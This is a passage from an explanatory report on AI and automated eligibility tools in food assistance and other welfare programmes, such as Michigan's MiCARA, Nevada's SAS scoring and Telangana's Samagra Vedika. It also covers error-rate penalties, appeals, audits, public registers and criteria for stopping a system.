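A household applies to the state, and a caseworker interviews a member and checks documents such as pay stubs. The monthly benefit is the maximum for a household of that size minus 30% of its net income, so a caseworker who understates that income by $200 overpays the household by $60. The household must later report certain changes and prove its eligibility again at regular intervals. Most errors are unintentional. Examples in a State of Michigan (2025) press release are a wrong pay stub, a miscalculated expense and a participant who forgets to report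 a change in income.

### Who may decide a SNAP claim

Under the Food and Nutrition Act, only merit staff (employees hired under civil service rules) may certify a household for SNAP, which excludes contractors' staff. According to the Food and Nutrition Service, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) agency that oversees SNAP, certification covers the interview, the decision on eligibility and amount, and later changes that could affect either. The agency, renamed the USDA Food and Nutrition Administration in June 2026, has seen systemic failures where states gave this work to private contractors.

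Because of this rule, a state that lets software decide SNAP claims by itself risks breaking federal law. But the rule does not specify how closely the employee must review a claim, so a state worker who accepts every flag without reading it still counts as a merit employee, just like one who phones the claimant.

The SNAP rule still stands, though it is under review. In March 2025 the federal personnel office advised states that they could choose their own staffing methods unless another law required a particular one. The Food and Nutrition Act does, so the advice did not abolish the rule. USDA Food and Nutrition Service's *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026) explains that the agency is still working out how the advice and the Act fit together. The agency also invites states to apply for demonstration projects in which non-merit staff would certify households. In such a project, one company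 could supply both the software that flags a claim and the person who decides it, so the state would need its own employees to check both.

### The 2024 framework and what remains of it

USDA's *Framework for State, Local, Tribal, and Territorial Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covers 16 nutrition programmes, including SNAP. It classes a tool as affecting people's rights even if it only recommends an eligibility decision to a caseworker. Under the framework, AI should not itself refuse, reduce or end a benefit. A trained person with the power to override should validate each such recommendation, and watching a batch of cases run through the software is not enough.

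Under the framework, caseworkers' workload should also allow for the scrutiny the state expects of them, and anyone who uses a tool to calculate benefits should be able to calculate them without it. States should observe staff at work to look for automation bias. The standard for human review is strict. If staff accept the output without proper scrutiny, the state should, for that reason alone, stop using the AI until it has reorganised the work and retrained them.

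States never had to follow USDA's framework, because USDA wrote it as recommendations and left binding rules for later. The framework also rested on an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025 and on a White House memorandum that M-25-21 has since replaced. USDA's *Artificial Intelligence Compliance Plan* (2025) follows M-25-21, and the department's AI strategy, USDA (2025), cites Trump's order on AI. M-25-21 binds federal agencies, so it does not give states a new standard for SNAP.

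The most important document for a state that wants to buy a system today is *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), a four-page memo from the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. For some simpler automation, states need only notify the federal agency. In Texas, for example, a program compares SNAP records with death records. If a person who lives alone exactly matches a death record, the program automatically sends a notice that the state intends to act against the benefit. The notice at least gives a living person wrongly recorded as dead a chance to respond.

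A state needs federal approval before it uses machine learning, or any other tool outside the memo's list that flags cases for more than the standard checks. It must explain how it will limit bias and how the tool will affect access to SNAP and the duties of merit staff. It must also describe how it will monitor accuracy and audit the tool's individual actions when someone appeals. These are useful questions, but the memo does not require the state to give staff manageable caseloads or the power to override the tool, or to publish its answers.

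### What an error will cost a state

The 2025 budget law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, makes states with a payment error rate of 6% or more pay part of SNAP benefits starting in October 2027 (fiscal year 2028). The states' share of administrative costs rises from 50% to 75% a year earlier, in fiscal year 2027, which the State of Michigan's web page *SNAP Payment Error Rate (PER)* mistakenly gives as the start of the benefit payments.

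For a state that pays out $2 billion a year in benefits, the brackets work as follows.

| Payment error rate | State's share of benefits | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|
| Below 6% | 0% | $0 |
| 6% to just under 8% | 5% | $100 million |
| 8% to just under 10% | 10% | $200 million |
| 10% or more | 15% | $300 million |

At a 6% error rate, this state's errors total $120 million. Removing $2 million of them would lower its rate to 5.9% and save it $100 million. A $1 million system would pay for itself if it improved the state's chance of getting below 6% by one percentage point. According to Brookings figures that Blake quotes, 35 states would have to contribute based on their rates for fiscal year 2025. States with especially high error rates can delay paying for up to two years. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congressional Delay of SNAP Cost Shift Urgently Needed to Protect Food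 Assistance* criticises this as unfair to more accurate states.

New software may also arrive too late to affect the first bills. For 2028, a state can use its rate from fiscal year 2025 or 2026, and each later bill depends on the rate from three years earlier. A system introduced in early 2027 can therefore first affect the bill for 2030.

### How a state can improve its rate by refusing people

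States measure the payment error rate by checking each month whether a random sample of participating households received the right amount. Federal staff then recheck about half of those cases. In fiscal year 2026 an error counts only if it exceeds $58, according to the USDA Food and Nutrition Service. Underpayments count too, so a state can't improve its error rate by paying participants too little.

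That sample leaves out eligible families whom the state refuses. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) point out in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that a wrongful refusal does not count as a payment error. But if a caseworker breaks a procedural rule while granting benefits to an otherwise eligible family, the family's entire benefit can sometimes count as one. A cautious manager will therefore want every document on file before approving benefits.

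States also check refusals. The Michigan Department of Health and Human Services, for example, tells claimants that its quality reviews cover decisions to deny, terminate or suspend benefits. The results go into a separate figure, the case and procedural error rate, which does not affect the state's share of the costs.

Suppose the state paying out $2 billion has errors of $130 million, a rate of 6.5%. Households with irregular wages receive $100 million of the benefits, and $20 million of that is wrong. If the state drove all these households out of the programme, including the eligible ones, it would have $110 million of errors in $1.9 billion of benefits. Its error rate would fall to 5.8%, and it would no longer owe $100 million.

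Repeated requests for documents can keep eligible people from getting food assistance. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Procedural Hurdles Deny Many Households in Need of SNAP Food Assistance* summarises a study of about ten years of records from one state. That state refused 35% of new applications for procedural reasons, such as an applicant not completing the process, and ended benefits for the same kind of reason in 32% of eligibility rechecks. People without earnings lost benefits this way just as often, although most were very probably still eligible. If each AI flag leads to another request for proof, more people will drop out of the process.

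SNAP has lost 5.5 million participants over the past year, according to PBS News' *Trump administration plans to make it harder to get grocery assistance* (2026), and a rule proposed in November could remove another 6.3 million by fiscal year 2029. In Arizona, ProPublica found that participation fell by nearly 47%, with about 180,000 children among those no longer participating. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Must Delay SNAP Cost Shift to Stanch SNAP Participation Losses* (2026) argues that the losses include people the new restrictions were not meant to affect. These losses mean that a state's error rate could improve over the next few years for reasons that have little to do with accuracy, but they are not evidence that AI caused the decline.

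### The case for the rule, and the part played by chance

There is a good argument for charging states for payment errors. They run the programme, so they can prevent many of the mistakes, and until now the federal government has paid for the benefits whether or not the amounts were right. Rachidi (2026), in *Why Congress Shouldn’t Change SNAP’s New Payment Error Approach*, adds that the debate has overlooked low-income households, whom improper payments affect most. Fewer errors would help these households. A family that gets $60 too much each month for a year can owe the state $720, and an underpaid family goes short of food until somebody notices.

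This argument strongly supports measuring accuracy and giving states a reason to improve it, but it gives less support to a formula that leaves out wrongful refusals. Congress could keep the charge and add wrongful refusals to the formula.

Bauer and Schanzenbach's main objection is that the official rate is an estimate from a sample, and its margin of error is large compared with the width of the brackets. They conclude from the 2023 rates that a state's bracket depends substantially on chance.

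Suppose the $2 billion state has a true error rate of 7.5% and its estimate has a standard error of one percentage point. In a typical year its measured rate could be between about 5.5% and 9.5%. The state has roughly a 63% chance of paying $100 million, a 30% chance of paying $200 million and a 7% chance of paying nothing, though its caseworkers perform equally well in each case.

Michigan is close to one of the boundaries. Its payment error rate was 9.53% in fiscal year 2024 and 9.89% in 2025, and it could owe about $300 million (McClallen, 2026, *Michigan spends $37.5M to lower SNAP payment error rate*). By the same arithmetic, another 0.11 points would add about $150 million. Chance alone can move the rate that far, so a drop after Michigan installs new software would not prove that the software works. The state is also retraining staff and redesigning its procedures, which would make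 it hard to isolate the effect of any one measure.

### MiCARA in Michigan

Michigan's tool is called the Michigan Case Accuracy Review Assistant, or MiCARA. Officials' statements to journalists and state senators describe the following process.

1. An applicant sends in documents, and separate software reads pay stubs and enters the figures.
2. Before the state approves the case, MiCARA goes through the file line by line. It combines AI with fixed rules to look for errors and inconsistencies, and it runs on Google's Vertex AI platform.
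3. It flags discrepancies for staff. The department can also aim it at the cases most likely to contain a payment error. David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told senators that most errors occur in households of one or two people, while the largest sums involve bigger households.
4. The caseworker, whom Michigan calls an eligibility specialist, resolves the discrepancy and makes the decision.

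Checking before the first payment lets the caseworker correct a mistake before the family builds up a debt. But it risks delaying that payment. Federal rules normally give a state 30 days to decide an application, and a family waiting for its first payment has nothing from SNAP to live on.

Knezek testified in March 2026 that the department had completed 17,500 of these reviews in three months. Blake reports that the reviews identified $150,000 in potential payment errors, about $8.57 per review. But in Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*, Knezek links the $150,000 to "about 1,500 case reads", which would be about $100 per case read.

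If $300 million is 10% of Michigan's benefits, the state pays out around $3 billion a year, and a 9.89% error rate comes to roughly $18 a month for each of its 1.4 million participants. Finding $8.57 per case, when many cases include several people, would suggest that the tool misses most errors or that the cases it read were unusually accurate, while finding $100 per case would be impressive. It is also unclear whether the $150,000 is a monthly sum that would have recurred, how much of it was underpayment, and how many of the potential errors were real.

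Officials have not disclosed how often MiCARA flags a correct case, and the published dollar total is consistent with very different rates. If it flagged 1,500 cases, for example, the total could come from 300 cases with errors averaging $500, which would mean 1,200 families faced questions about correct claims. It could also come from 1,400 cases with errors averaging about $107, which would mean only 100 families did.

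The state also has not shown how its caseworkers respond to flags. Erin Stover, a department spokesperson, said the specialist "remains responsible for every eligibility decision". Her statement leaves open whether specialists have time to examine each flag.

In July 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union of Michigan made a detailed records request, *Michigan’s Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026). It asked whether staff can see the tool's reasoning or only its output, and how accurate the tool is for applicants with limited English or incomplete paperwork. It also asked for the state's application for federal approval, which the 2025 memo appears to require for such a tool. Stover had told reporters that Michigan's own technology department approves the tools the agency uses, but that is separate from federal approval. Applicants learn that the state may verify their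 information through "data matching and review processes", a phrase few would take to mean AI.

The concern is greater in Michigan because of MiDAS, the state's earlier system for detecting unemployment fraud, which also relied on discrepancies. MiCARA has better safeguards in principle, since a caseworker handles each case. But if caseworkers adopt Knezek's language about likely fraud, they may treat a missing pay stub as concealment.

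### Nevada, West Virginia and Florida

Nevada has spent about $1 million on software from the company SAS that scores people who already receive SNAP. According to SAS, the state gets monthly risk scores and can rank cases by the likelihood of error and the amount of money at stake. Ranking by money will tend to move larger households up the list because they receive larger benefits, even if their claims are no more likely to be wrong. Unlike in Michigan, a false flag here threatens money that a family is already living on, and a caseworker who wrongly confirms it may also create a debt.

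SAS reports that Nevada's caseworkers found $130,000 in monthly overpayments after the first two months. If those errors would otherwise have continued for a year, correcting them saves $1.56 million, more than the software cost. But Nevada needs a much larger reduction in errors. SAS puts the state's possible penalty at $52 million. If that is a 5% share of benefits, Nevada issues about $1.04 billion a year, and the overpayments found are about 0.15% of the monthly total. A state official hoped that this system and a separate income check could together lower the error rate by up to two percentage points. More data may improve the results, as SAS predicts. The company gives no figure for underpayments, although finding those would also lower the error rate.

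SAS also expects the model to become better at separating honest mistakes from deliberate fraud. That would require cases in which investigators had established intent. According to Blake, Nevada says the system has caused no wrongful refusals or delays. To know this, the state would have had to recheck the refusals and time the reviews, and its methods would be worth publishing.

West Virginia has paid nearly $900,000 for the same product and expects it to be fully operational by early 2027. The product's precision in Nevada may not carry over to West Virginia, so the state should run its own blind check on a random sample of old cases before the system affects anyone.

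Florida's plan is less developed. Garcia reports in *Florida may hire an AI vendor* that Republican leaders in the legislature added $4 million for an AI contract to the state budget just before they completed it. In August seven members of Congress objected to spending the money on "new and relatively unproven technology". They have a point about the evidence, but Florida can still address it by making payment depend on an independent test and requiring the vendor to report false flags.

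### Cancelled ration cards in Telangana

In the Indian state of Telangana, poor households use ration cards to buy subsidised food. Officials relied on a system called Samagra Vedika to find households that were ineligible because they owned things such as a car. The system combines records from many government databases. Because names and addresses are often spelled differently across databases, it estimates which records belong to the same person. Samagra Vedika could link people whose details were only similar, whereas the Texas program requires a perfect match before it sends a notice.

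An Al Jazeera investigation published in January 2024 described the case of Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad. The system had recorded her husband, a rickshaw puller named Syed Ali, as the owner of a car that belonged to another man, Syed Hyder Ali. Bee went from office to office to explain that her family had no car, but officials believed the system. They could have overruled it, and a visit to her home would have given them good reason to do so.

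Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards between 2014 and 2019 and rejected about 142,000 new applications, according to the same investigation. The software came into use during that period, so it may not account for all of these decisions. The state did not warn people before cancelling their cards, and they then had to prove they were entitled to food.

In April 2022, after a petition by the activist S. Q. Masood, India's Supreme Court ordered the state to check the cancelled cards in the field. About 492,000 households applied for a check. By July, officials had processed 205,734 of these applications and found 15,471 (7.5%) of those households eligible.

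The 7.5% figure covers only people who heard about the checks and applied, so it doesn't establish that the system was right more than nine times out of ten. Some households had been without a card for years by then, and others may have moved away, died or given up. The figure also comes from officials of the government that had cancelled the cards, so it is not an independent measure of the system's mistakes. Even if it is accurate, more than 15,000 households lost subsidised food that a home visit could have let them keep.

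American caseworkers normally interview applicants, so they can ask about the car. Like the officials in Hyderabad, they have to choose between a record and a person's word.

### What each agency would have to publish

Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia all say their systems assist caseworkers, who make the decisions. The list below shows what each state would have to publish to prove this, and Florida could write the same items into its contract. The list draws on the ACLU's request, the 2024 framework and the methods for measuring oversight described earlier. None of the items would reveal a claimant's identity or a vendor's code.

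1. **Federal approval.** The application to USDA and the reply, or the state's reasons for thinking that it did not need approval.
2. **Flags and outcomes.** The number of cases the tool read and flagged, and how many flagged households then had their benefit raised, lowered, refused or left alone. The median and longest delays belong here too.
3. **False flags and missed errors.** The results of a full review of randomly chosen cases, both flagged and unflagged, by staff who cannot see the tool's output.
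4. **Caseworkers' corrections.** How often staff rejected false flags in seeded test cases, and how often they wrongly cleared real errors.
5. **Time and authority.** The minutes available for each flagged case, a picture of what the caseworker sees, and the written instruction on when she may disregard a flag.
6. **Refusals.** The rates of wrongful and procedural refusals before and after launch, printed beside the payment error rate. The state should add how many refused households reapplied successfully within three months.
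7. **Differences between groups.** The figures for false flags, corrections and refusals by language, disability, household size and type of income.
8. **Notice to applicants.** The exact words that tell people about the AI, and how they can ask a person to correct their data.

A state that can manage only two of these at first should choose the caseworkers' corrections and the refusals. If caseworkers reject most false flags and refusals have not risen, the state's claim that caseworkers make the final decision becomes credible. If the payment error rate falls while wrongful refusals rise, the state may be saving money by denying aid to eligible families, even if its caseworkers' job descriptions give them the final decision.

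## Appeals, audits and stopping a system

The payment error rate excludes families that a state wrongly refuses food assistance. The refusal stands unless the family challenges it or the agency finds the mistake.

### What a claimant needs in order to object

If Marta had skipped the phone call and stopped Ana Kovač's food voucher for undeclared income, Kovač would have needed five things to get it back.

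| What she needs | What happens without it |
|---|---|
| Notice that software played a part | She argues about the law when the fault is in a database |
| Reasons specific to her case | She cannot tell which fact to dispute |
| The data the city relied on | She cannot show that the €2,610 included back pay |
| A reviewer who accepts new evidence and can reach a different result | The second decision repeats the first |
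| Payment while she waits | She gives up, or wins after falling behind with the rent |

The strongest protection in American law is continued payment during an appeal. In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that an authority must offer a hearing before it ends welfare payments, because a recipient may have nothing to live on while she contests the decision. A SNAP household that requests a hearing in time usually keeps its benefit until the decision. If it loses, it must repay what it received while waiting, which may deter people with good cases. New applicants don't have this protection because they have no payments to continue.

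Laws and research on algorithms have concentrated on explaining decisions. Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that explanations are of little use without evidence. A person who learns that her risk score was 0.73 can't check it or show that it was calculated using someone else's wages. Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, some of them about benefits. Among the finished cases, people who obtained at least some evidence about the system won 101 of 109, while those who obtained none won 1 of 11.

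The gap is large, but it doesn't prove that having evidence helps people win. Stewart coded every case alone and acknowledges that disputes that reach court are unusual. Stewart also counted people as having partial evidence if they could make specific, testable claims about the system, which is easier for someone with a strong case. Stewart's proposal is more useful than the percentages. It would let people rerun a decision with different inputs and see whether the result changes. Kovač could enter €1,490 instead of €2,610 and see that she would get a €90 voucher. The city would not have to disclose any code. A lawyer would still have to assess whether the rule itself was legal.

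### What European law lets her ask

The EU's Court of Justice came close to the same idea in February 2025, in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract after Dun & Bradstreet ran an automated credit check. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, but CK could not get a usable answer from Dun & Bradstreet.

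The court held that the company must explain, in an understandable form, the procedure and principles it had actually applied to CK's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Telling CK how far different data would have changed the result might be. If a company believes that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in an explanation. A benefits agency therefore can't refuse to explain a decision simply by saying that its supplier's model is secret.

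This right applies only to decisions that are automated in the sense of Article 22, so the agency can reply that it does not apply if a caseworker really decided the claim. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of these cases, because it applies to decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of a high-risk system's output, including decisions by a person. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the claimant considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Ines could answer such a request from her original notes, but Peter has only a score and no recorded reasons.

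Article 86 entitles the claimant to an explanation but not to a new decision. She also has to ask for the explanation, so she must already know about the system. Agencies may argue that she can't rely on the article before December 2027, when the rules that classify benefit systems as high-risk start to apply.

### Arkansas: an algorithm replaced the nurses' judgement

Until 2016, nurses in Arkansas decided how many hours of home care a disabled person on Medicaid should receive. The state then introduced an algorithm that used each person's assessment answers to place them in a group with a set number of hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. A nurse still visited to ask the questions but could not change the result.

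Bradley Ledgerwood and other recipients sued. Their lawyers obtained documents and testimony that claimants had not received with their decisions, and found mistakes in the software, including one in how it handled cerebral palsy. But the recipients won on the narrower ground that the department had not properly notified the public before adopting the rule, as state law required. Its notice had not explained that an algorithm would replace the nurses' discretion. The Arkansas Supreme Court upheld a temporary order for the plaintiffs in 2017, and a lower court barred the algorithm in 2018.

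The case stopped the system, but no court decided how many hours anyone needed. The state could still adopt another algorithm if it gave proper notice.

### Spain: the source code of BOSCO

Vulnerable households in Spain can get a discount on their electricity. The supplier checks each application with BOSCO, a government program that determines whether the household qualifies. Civio, a foundation that campaigns for transparency, asked for the program's source code in 2018. Spain's transparency council ordered the ministry to release the technical specification and test results but not the code. Civio's *Towards transparency of automated decisions* lists documents that include the ministry's functional analysis and use cases. Civio concluded from such material that BOSCO was refusing people who qualified, including some widowed pensioners.

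Two courts then refused to order the release of the code. According to the Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025), they held that releasing it would infringe intellectual property and could help attackers reach tax records or details of disability and gender-based violence. The second court also accepted the government's argument that the program was merely a tool, since people could still challenge the decision it led to. But one household would struggle to discover that a program makes the same legal mistake for everyone in its position.

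On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ruled that the ministry should give Civio the code. Civio had offered to accept only the part that makes the decision, which it wanted to compare with the law. That comparison is possible because BOSCO follows rules that people wrote. For a learned model, the code would reveal little without the trained weights and some way to test them. Civio still did not have BOSCO's code at the end of 2025, according to its *Management Report 2025*.

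### South Africa: the bank deposit that counted as income

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant pays R370 a month, about $23, to adults under 60 with little or no income. About eight million people receive it. Under the rules challenged in court, people could apply only online. Software compared their details with government databases, such as tax and student aid records, and checked how much money had entered their bank account that month. If the total was above R624, the system refused the grant. Applicants could appeal online but could not submit new evidence.

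The Institute for Economic Justice, a think tank, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged these rules in the High Court of South Africa. In January 2025 a judge in Pretoria struck down much of the design (*Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development*, 2025). Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, because they still listed people who had stopped studying or claiming unemployment insurance. The judge called it absurd to expect applicants to keep the government's records up to date.

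The bank check used current data, but it counted every deposit as income, including gifts and money held for a relative. The judge ruled that income means money a person regularly receives from work, business or investments. He declared both checks invalid and found that the government had used them to reduce the number of recipients and save money. He also ordered the government to accept applications at its offices and new evidence on appeal. The government had conceded that the appeal was too narrow. Each month, between 10% and 15% of approved applicants did not receive their money, and the judge ordered a plan to fix this within four months.

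The judge did let the government keep asking applicants how they support themselves, and he agreed that a grant on this scale needs protection against fraud. The legal scholar Mark Gaffley likewise stresses in *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (Wits University, 2026) that automated decisions are not inherently unlawful.

The judgment does not establish how many people the checks wrongly refused. Approvals fell from 10.9 million to 5.6 million between March and April 2022, but the government had also lowered the income limit, so the checks can't explain the whole fall. The campaigners cited a 2021 report's estimate that the system refused 35% of eligible people, which was based partly on discussions with officials about old unemployment data. At the appeal hearing they put the database error rate at 33% and said that 99% of appeals failed, according to allAfrica's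 *SRD Grant Battle Reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (2026). That failure rate does not show that the refusals were right, because a tribunal that may consider only the original information will tend to reach the same result.

The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the government's appeal on 25 August 2026. The Treasury warned that expanding the grant as ordered could cost up to R139 billion a year, according to *Judges Grill Treasury On SRD Grant* (Damons, 2026). That figure covers more than the cost of more accurate checks, because the order also deals with the size of the grant and the income limit. The judges asked whether people who can't afford a phone should have to apply online. They had not ruled by 25 November, according to *Decision on basic income support delayed until court ruling on SRD grant* (Damons, 2026). An appeal normally suspends such an order, so the people who won in January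 2025 may still be waiting to benefit.

### Why appeals undercount mistakes

Many people who get a wrong decision never appeal, sometimes because they are afraid of losing the benefits they still have. An agency that counts only successful appeals will therefore miss most of its errors.

Suppose an agency refuses 10,000 claims a year, 1,500 of them wrongly. One in ten claimants appeals when the refusal is wrong, compared with one in fifty when it is right.

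| | Wrong refusals | Correct refusals |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,500 | 8,500 |
| Appealed | 150 | 170 |
| Overturned | 120 | 0 |

The true error rate is 15%, but nobody can calculate it from the appeals. The agency could cite the 1.2% of its refusals that reviewers overturned, while a critic could cite the 37.5% of appeals that succeeded.

A random audit can estimate how often refusals are wrong. Suppose blind second reviewers recheck 400 refusals and find 60 mistakes. The true error rate is then probably between 12% and 19%. At two hours a case, the audit takes 800 hours, or about half a year's work for one caseworker.

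Refusals are only part of the picture, so the agency needs other random samples too.

| Random sample | Mistakes it can find |
|---|---|
| Refusals, reductions and stopped benefits | People who lost money and did not appeal |
| Grants | Overpayments, and people who received less than they were due |
| Unflagged claims | Fraud and error that the model missed |
| Abandoned applications | Eligible people who gave up during the checks |

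The agency must correct the mistakes that auditors find, not just use them to estimate how many other people are affected. Otherwise it will knowingly leave 60 people without money.

### What to monitor after launch

The audits show whether wrong refusals are rising. The agency also has to measure how long each decision takes, counting from when the claimant applies. If the count restarts whenever staff request another document, a household can wait ten weeks and be recorded as waiting two.

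An audit should break down wrong refusals and delays by group. Appeal figures are a poor guide because a group that rarely appeals may be getting good decisions or may be unable to read the decision letters.

Before installing an update, staff should run it on the stored test claims and explain every result that changes. After installing it, they should compare refusals, flags and delays with those of previous weeks. This comparison has to continue because results can also shift without an update, for example when an employer changes how it reports wages.

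### What a public register reveals

Outsiders can use these figures only if the agency publishes them. Many Dutch authorities describe their algorithms in public registers. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines the register entry for Avola, a tool that applies benefit rules and helps caseworkers in an unnamed Dutch city decide who is eligible. The researchers worked with eight people from the city, a municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups to find out how much of the system they could reconstruct from the entry.

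The entry names Avola's data sources, the laws it applies and how to complain. It states that caseworkers have the final say and that the city has assessed the effects on data protection and fundamental rights. But it leaves out what those assessments found, how much time caseworkers have and what happens when they disagree with the tool. Participants could not tell how the city handles complaints in practice.

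City staff let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. Where the form asked how the city measured errors, the city answered that they were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. It could not have known the errors were marginal without counting them. The document also mentioned "legal tests" before launch but did not describe them, so an ombudsman could not use it to check whether Avola applied the law correctly. A member of the ombudsman's staff said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power".

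This small study covered one entry and included no claimants, caseworkers or developers. Other entries may be better. Still, an agency could make any register more useful by adding the latest audit results, the date of the last update and the number of decisions it has corrected.

### Whether systems drift from support to control

In *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration*, Dedyaev (2026) compares six American systems and argues that their purpose tends to drift from supporting people to controlling them, while movement back is rare and expensive. He attributes this "institutional ratchet" to the fact that officials can easily put money saved or fraud detected into a budget request, but find it harder to count the crises a programme prevented. New York's labour department, for example, publicly claimed to have prevented more than $36 billion in unemployment fraud but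 could not document the figure for state auditors.

For Dedyaev, the decisive factor is who bears the loss from a false positive. A Los Angeles County programme predicts who may become homeless and offers them help. If the prediction is wrong, the county has spent money on someone who would have managed without help, whereas claimants bore the losses from MiDAS's mistakes.

| System | What Dedyaev found | Does it fit the claim of drift? |
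|---|---|---|
| New York unemployment fraud detection | An emergency tool became permanent | Partly |
| MiDAS | Automated fraud findings took nine years to undo | Yes, though they began in the year the system was launched |
| Illinois Medicaid managed care | The state extended a scheme that assigns people to a health plan if they don't choose one | Partly |
| Allegheny child-welfare score | Later reporting paid more attention to support | No |
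| Washington foster care | Legislators twice strengthened support at fairly low cost | No |
| Los Angeles homelessness prevention | The programme kept its focus on support | No |

Dedyaev chose Los Angeles as a case where drift could have happened but did not. He acknowledges that he did all the coding himself, that some evidence from Los Angeles is still unpublished, and that systems that cause conflict leave more documents behind. He also notes that he selected each case to illustrate part of his theory, so the table can't show how common drift is.

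A more serious problem is that Dedyaev distinguishes support from control by who bears the consequences of errors, so it is hardly surprising that systems look supportive when the state bears them. The programmes also do different things, and an unnecessary offer of help usually does less harm than a false accusation of fraud. A better test would compare similar fraud systems in agencies that keep paying during checks and agencies that don't.

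The six cases make the ratchet plausible, especially for fraud detection, but they don't establish that systems drift unless the state pays for errors. An agency should still keep paying the claimant during a dispute, because this protects the claimant and gives the agency a reason to finish the check.

### When to stop the system

People who have spent two years on a system will usually want a few more months to fix it. An agency should therefore decide before launch what would make it stop the system, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. Norhaven, the invented city with the food vouchers, adopts these limits.

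| What Norhaven checks | When it stops using the software |
|---|---|
| 300 random refusals each quarter | More than 30 are wrong |
| Time from application to decision | More than 5% of households wait over 30 days |
| Differences between groups | One group's rate of wrong refusals is over twice the city's, and a larger sample confirms it |
| Updates | A new version changes a stored result and nobody can explain why |
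| Seeded test cases | Caseworkers catch fewer than half of the errors |
| Legality | A court or the city's lawyer finds that the software misapplies the law |
| The audit itself | It is more than a month late |

Before the city bought the software, 6% of its refusals were wrong. At that rate, a sample of 300 refusals should contain about 18 mistakes and would very rarely contain more than 30. If the rate doubled to 12%, the audit would trigger a stop about five times in six. The city also needs the limit on late audits, because otherwise it could avoid every other limit by stopping the audits.

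An official outside the project can stop the software without asking anyone, but only the city council can restart it. If an update caused the problem, restoring the old version may be enough. If there is a legal error, the city must stop the affected function that day.

Norhaven must also be able to work without the software. That would take all eight of its caseworkers, instead of the five it needs with the software. If it dismisses the other three, it will be unable to stop the system without making families wait for food. It can instead have those three caseworkers audit refusals, which takes 900 hours a year at 45 minutes per refusal, and help with the backlog of harder claims.

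### Reopening old decisions and repaying people

Stopping the software helps future claimants, but the agency still has to find the people it has already harmed.

1. **Stop the losses.** The agency pauses debt collection based on the affected decisions and resumes payments that it stopped.
2. **Keep the evidence.** It preserves the logs, the data and every version of the software. The AI Act's six-month minimum for logs is too short for this, because some errors come to light years later.
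3. **Find everyone affected.** With fixed rules, staff can run old claims through a corrected version. With a learned model, they have to reread the refusals and reductions that followed a flag. The search should include people who never appealed, abandoned their claim or have died.
4. **Decide again.** The agency does this without waiting for people to apply. Telangana rechecked cancelled ration cards only for households that asked, which left out most of them. If the agency has lost the evidence, it should decide in the claimant's favour.
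5. **Repay the money.** This includes missed benefits, penalties, seized tax refunds and interest. The repayment must not reduce other benefits. A Norhaven household that wrongly lost a €120 voucher for 14 months is owed €1,680, which would put it over the city's monthly income limit if the city counted the payment as income.
6. **Correct other records.** The agency removes false fraud markers and tells every body that received them.
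7. **Explain the result.** Each person receives the new calculation and can challenge it. The agency publishes how many people it has repaid and how many it has not found.

Some people will also have lost a home or taken on expensive debt, and these losses take longer to assess. The agency should pay the missed benefits first and consider the other losses separately. Then nobody has to wait years for a sum that the agency could have calculated in a week, and the agency can still examine larger claims properly. The Dutch childcare compensation scheme has had trouble both paying people promptly and examining larger claims properly.
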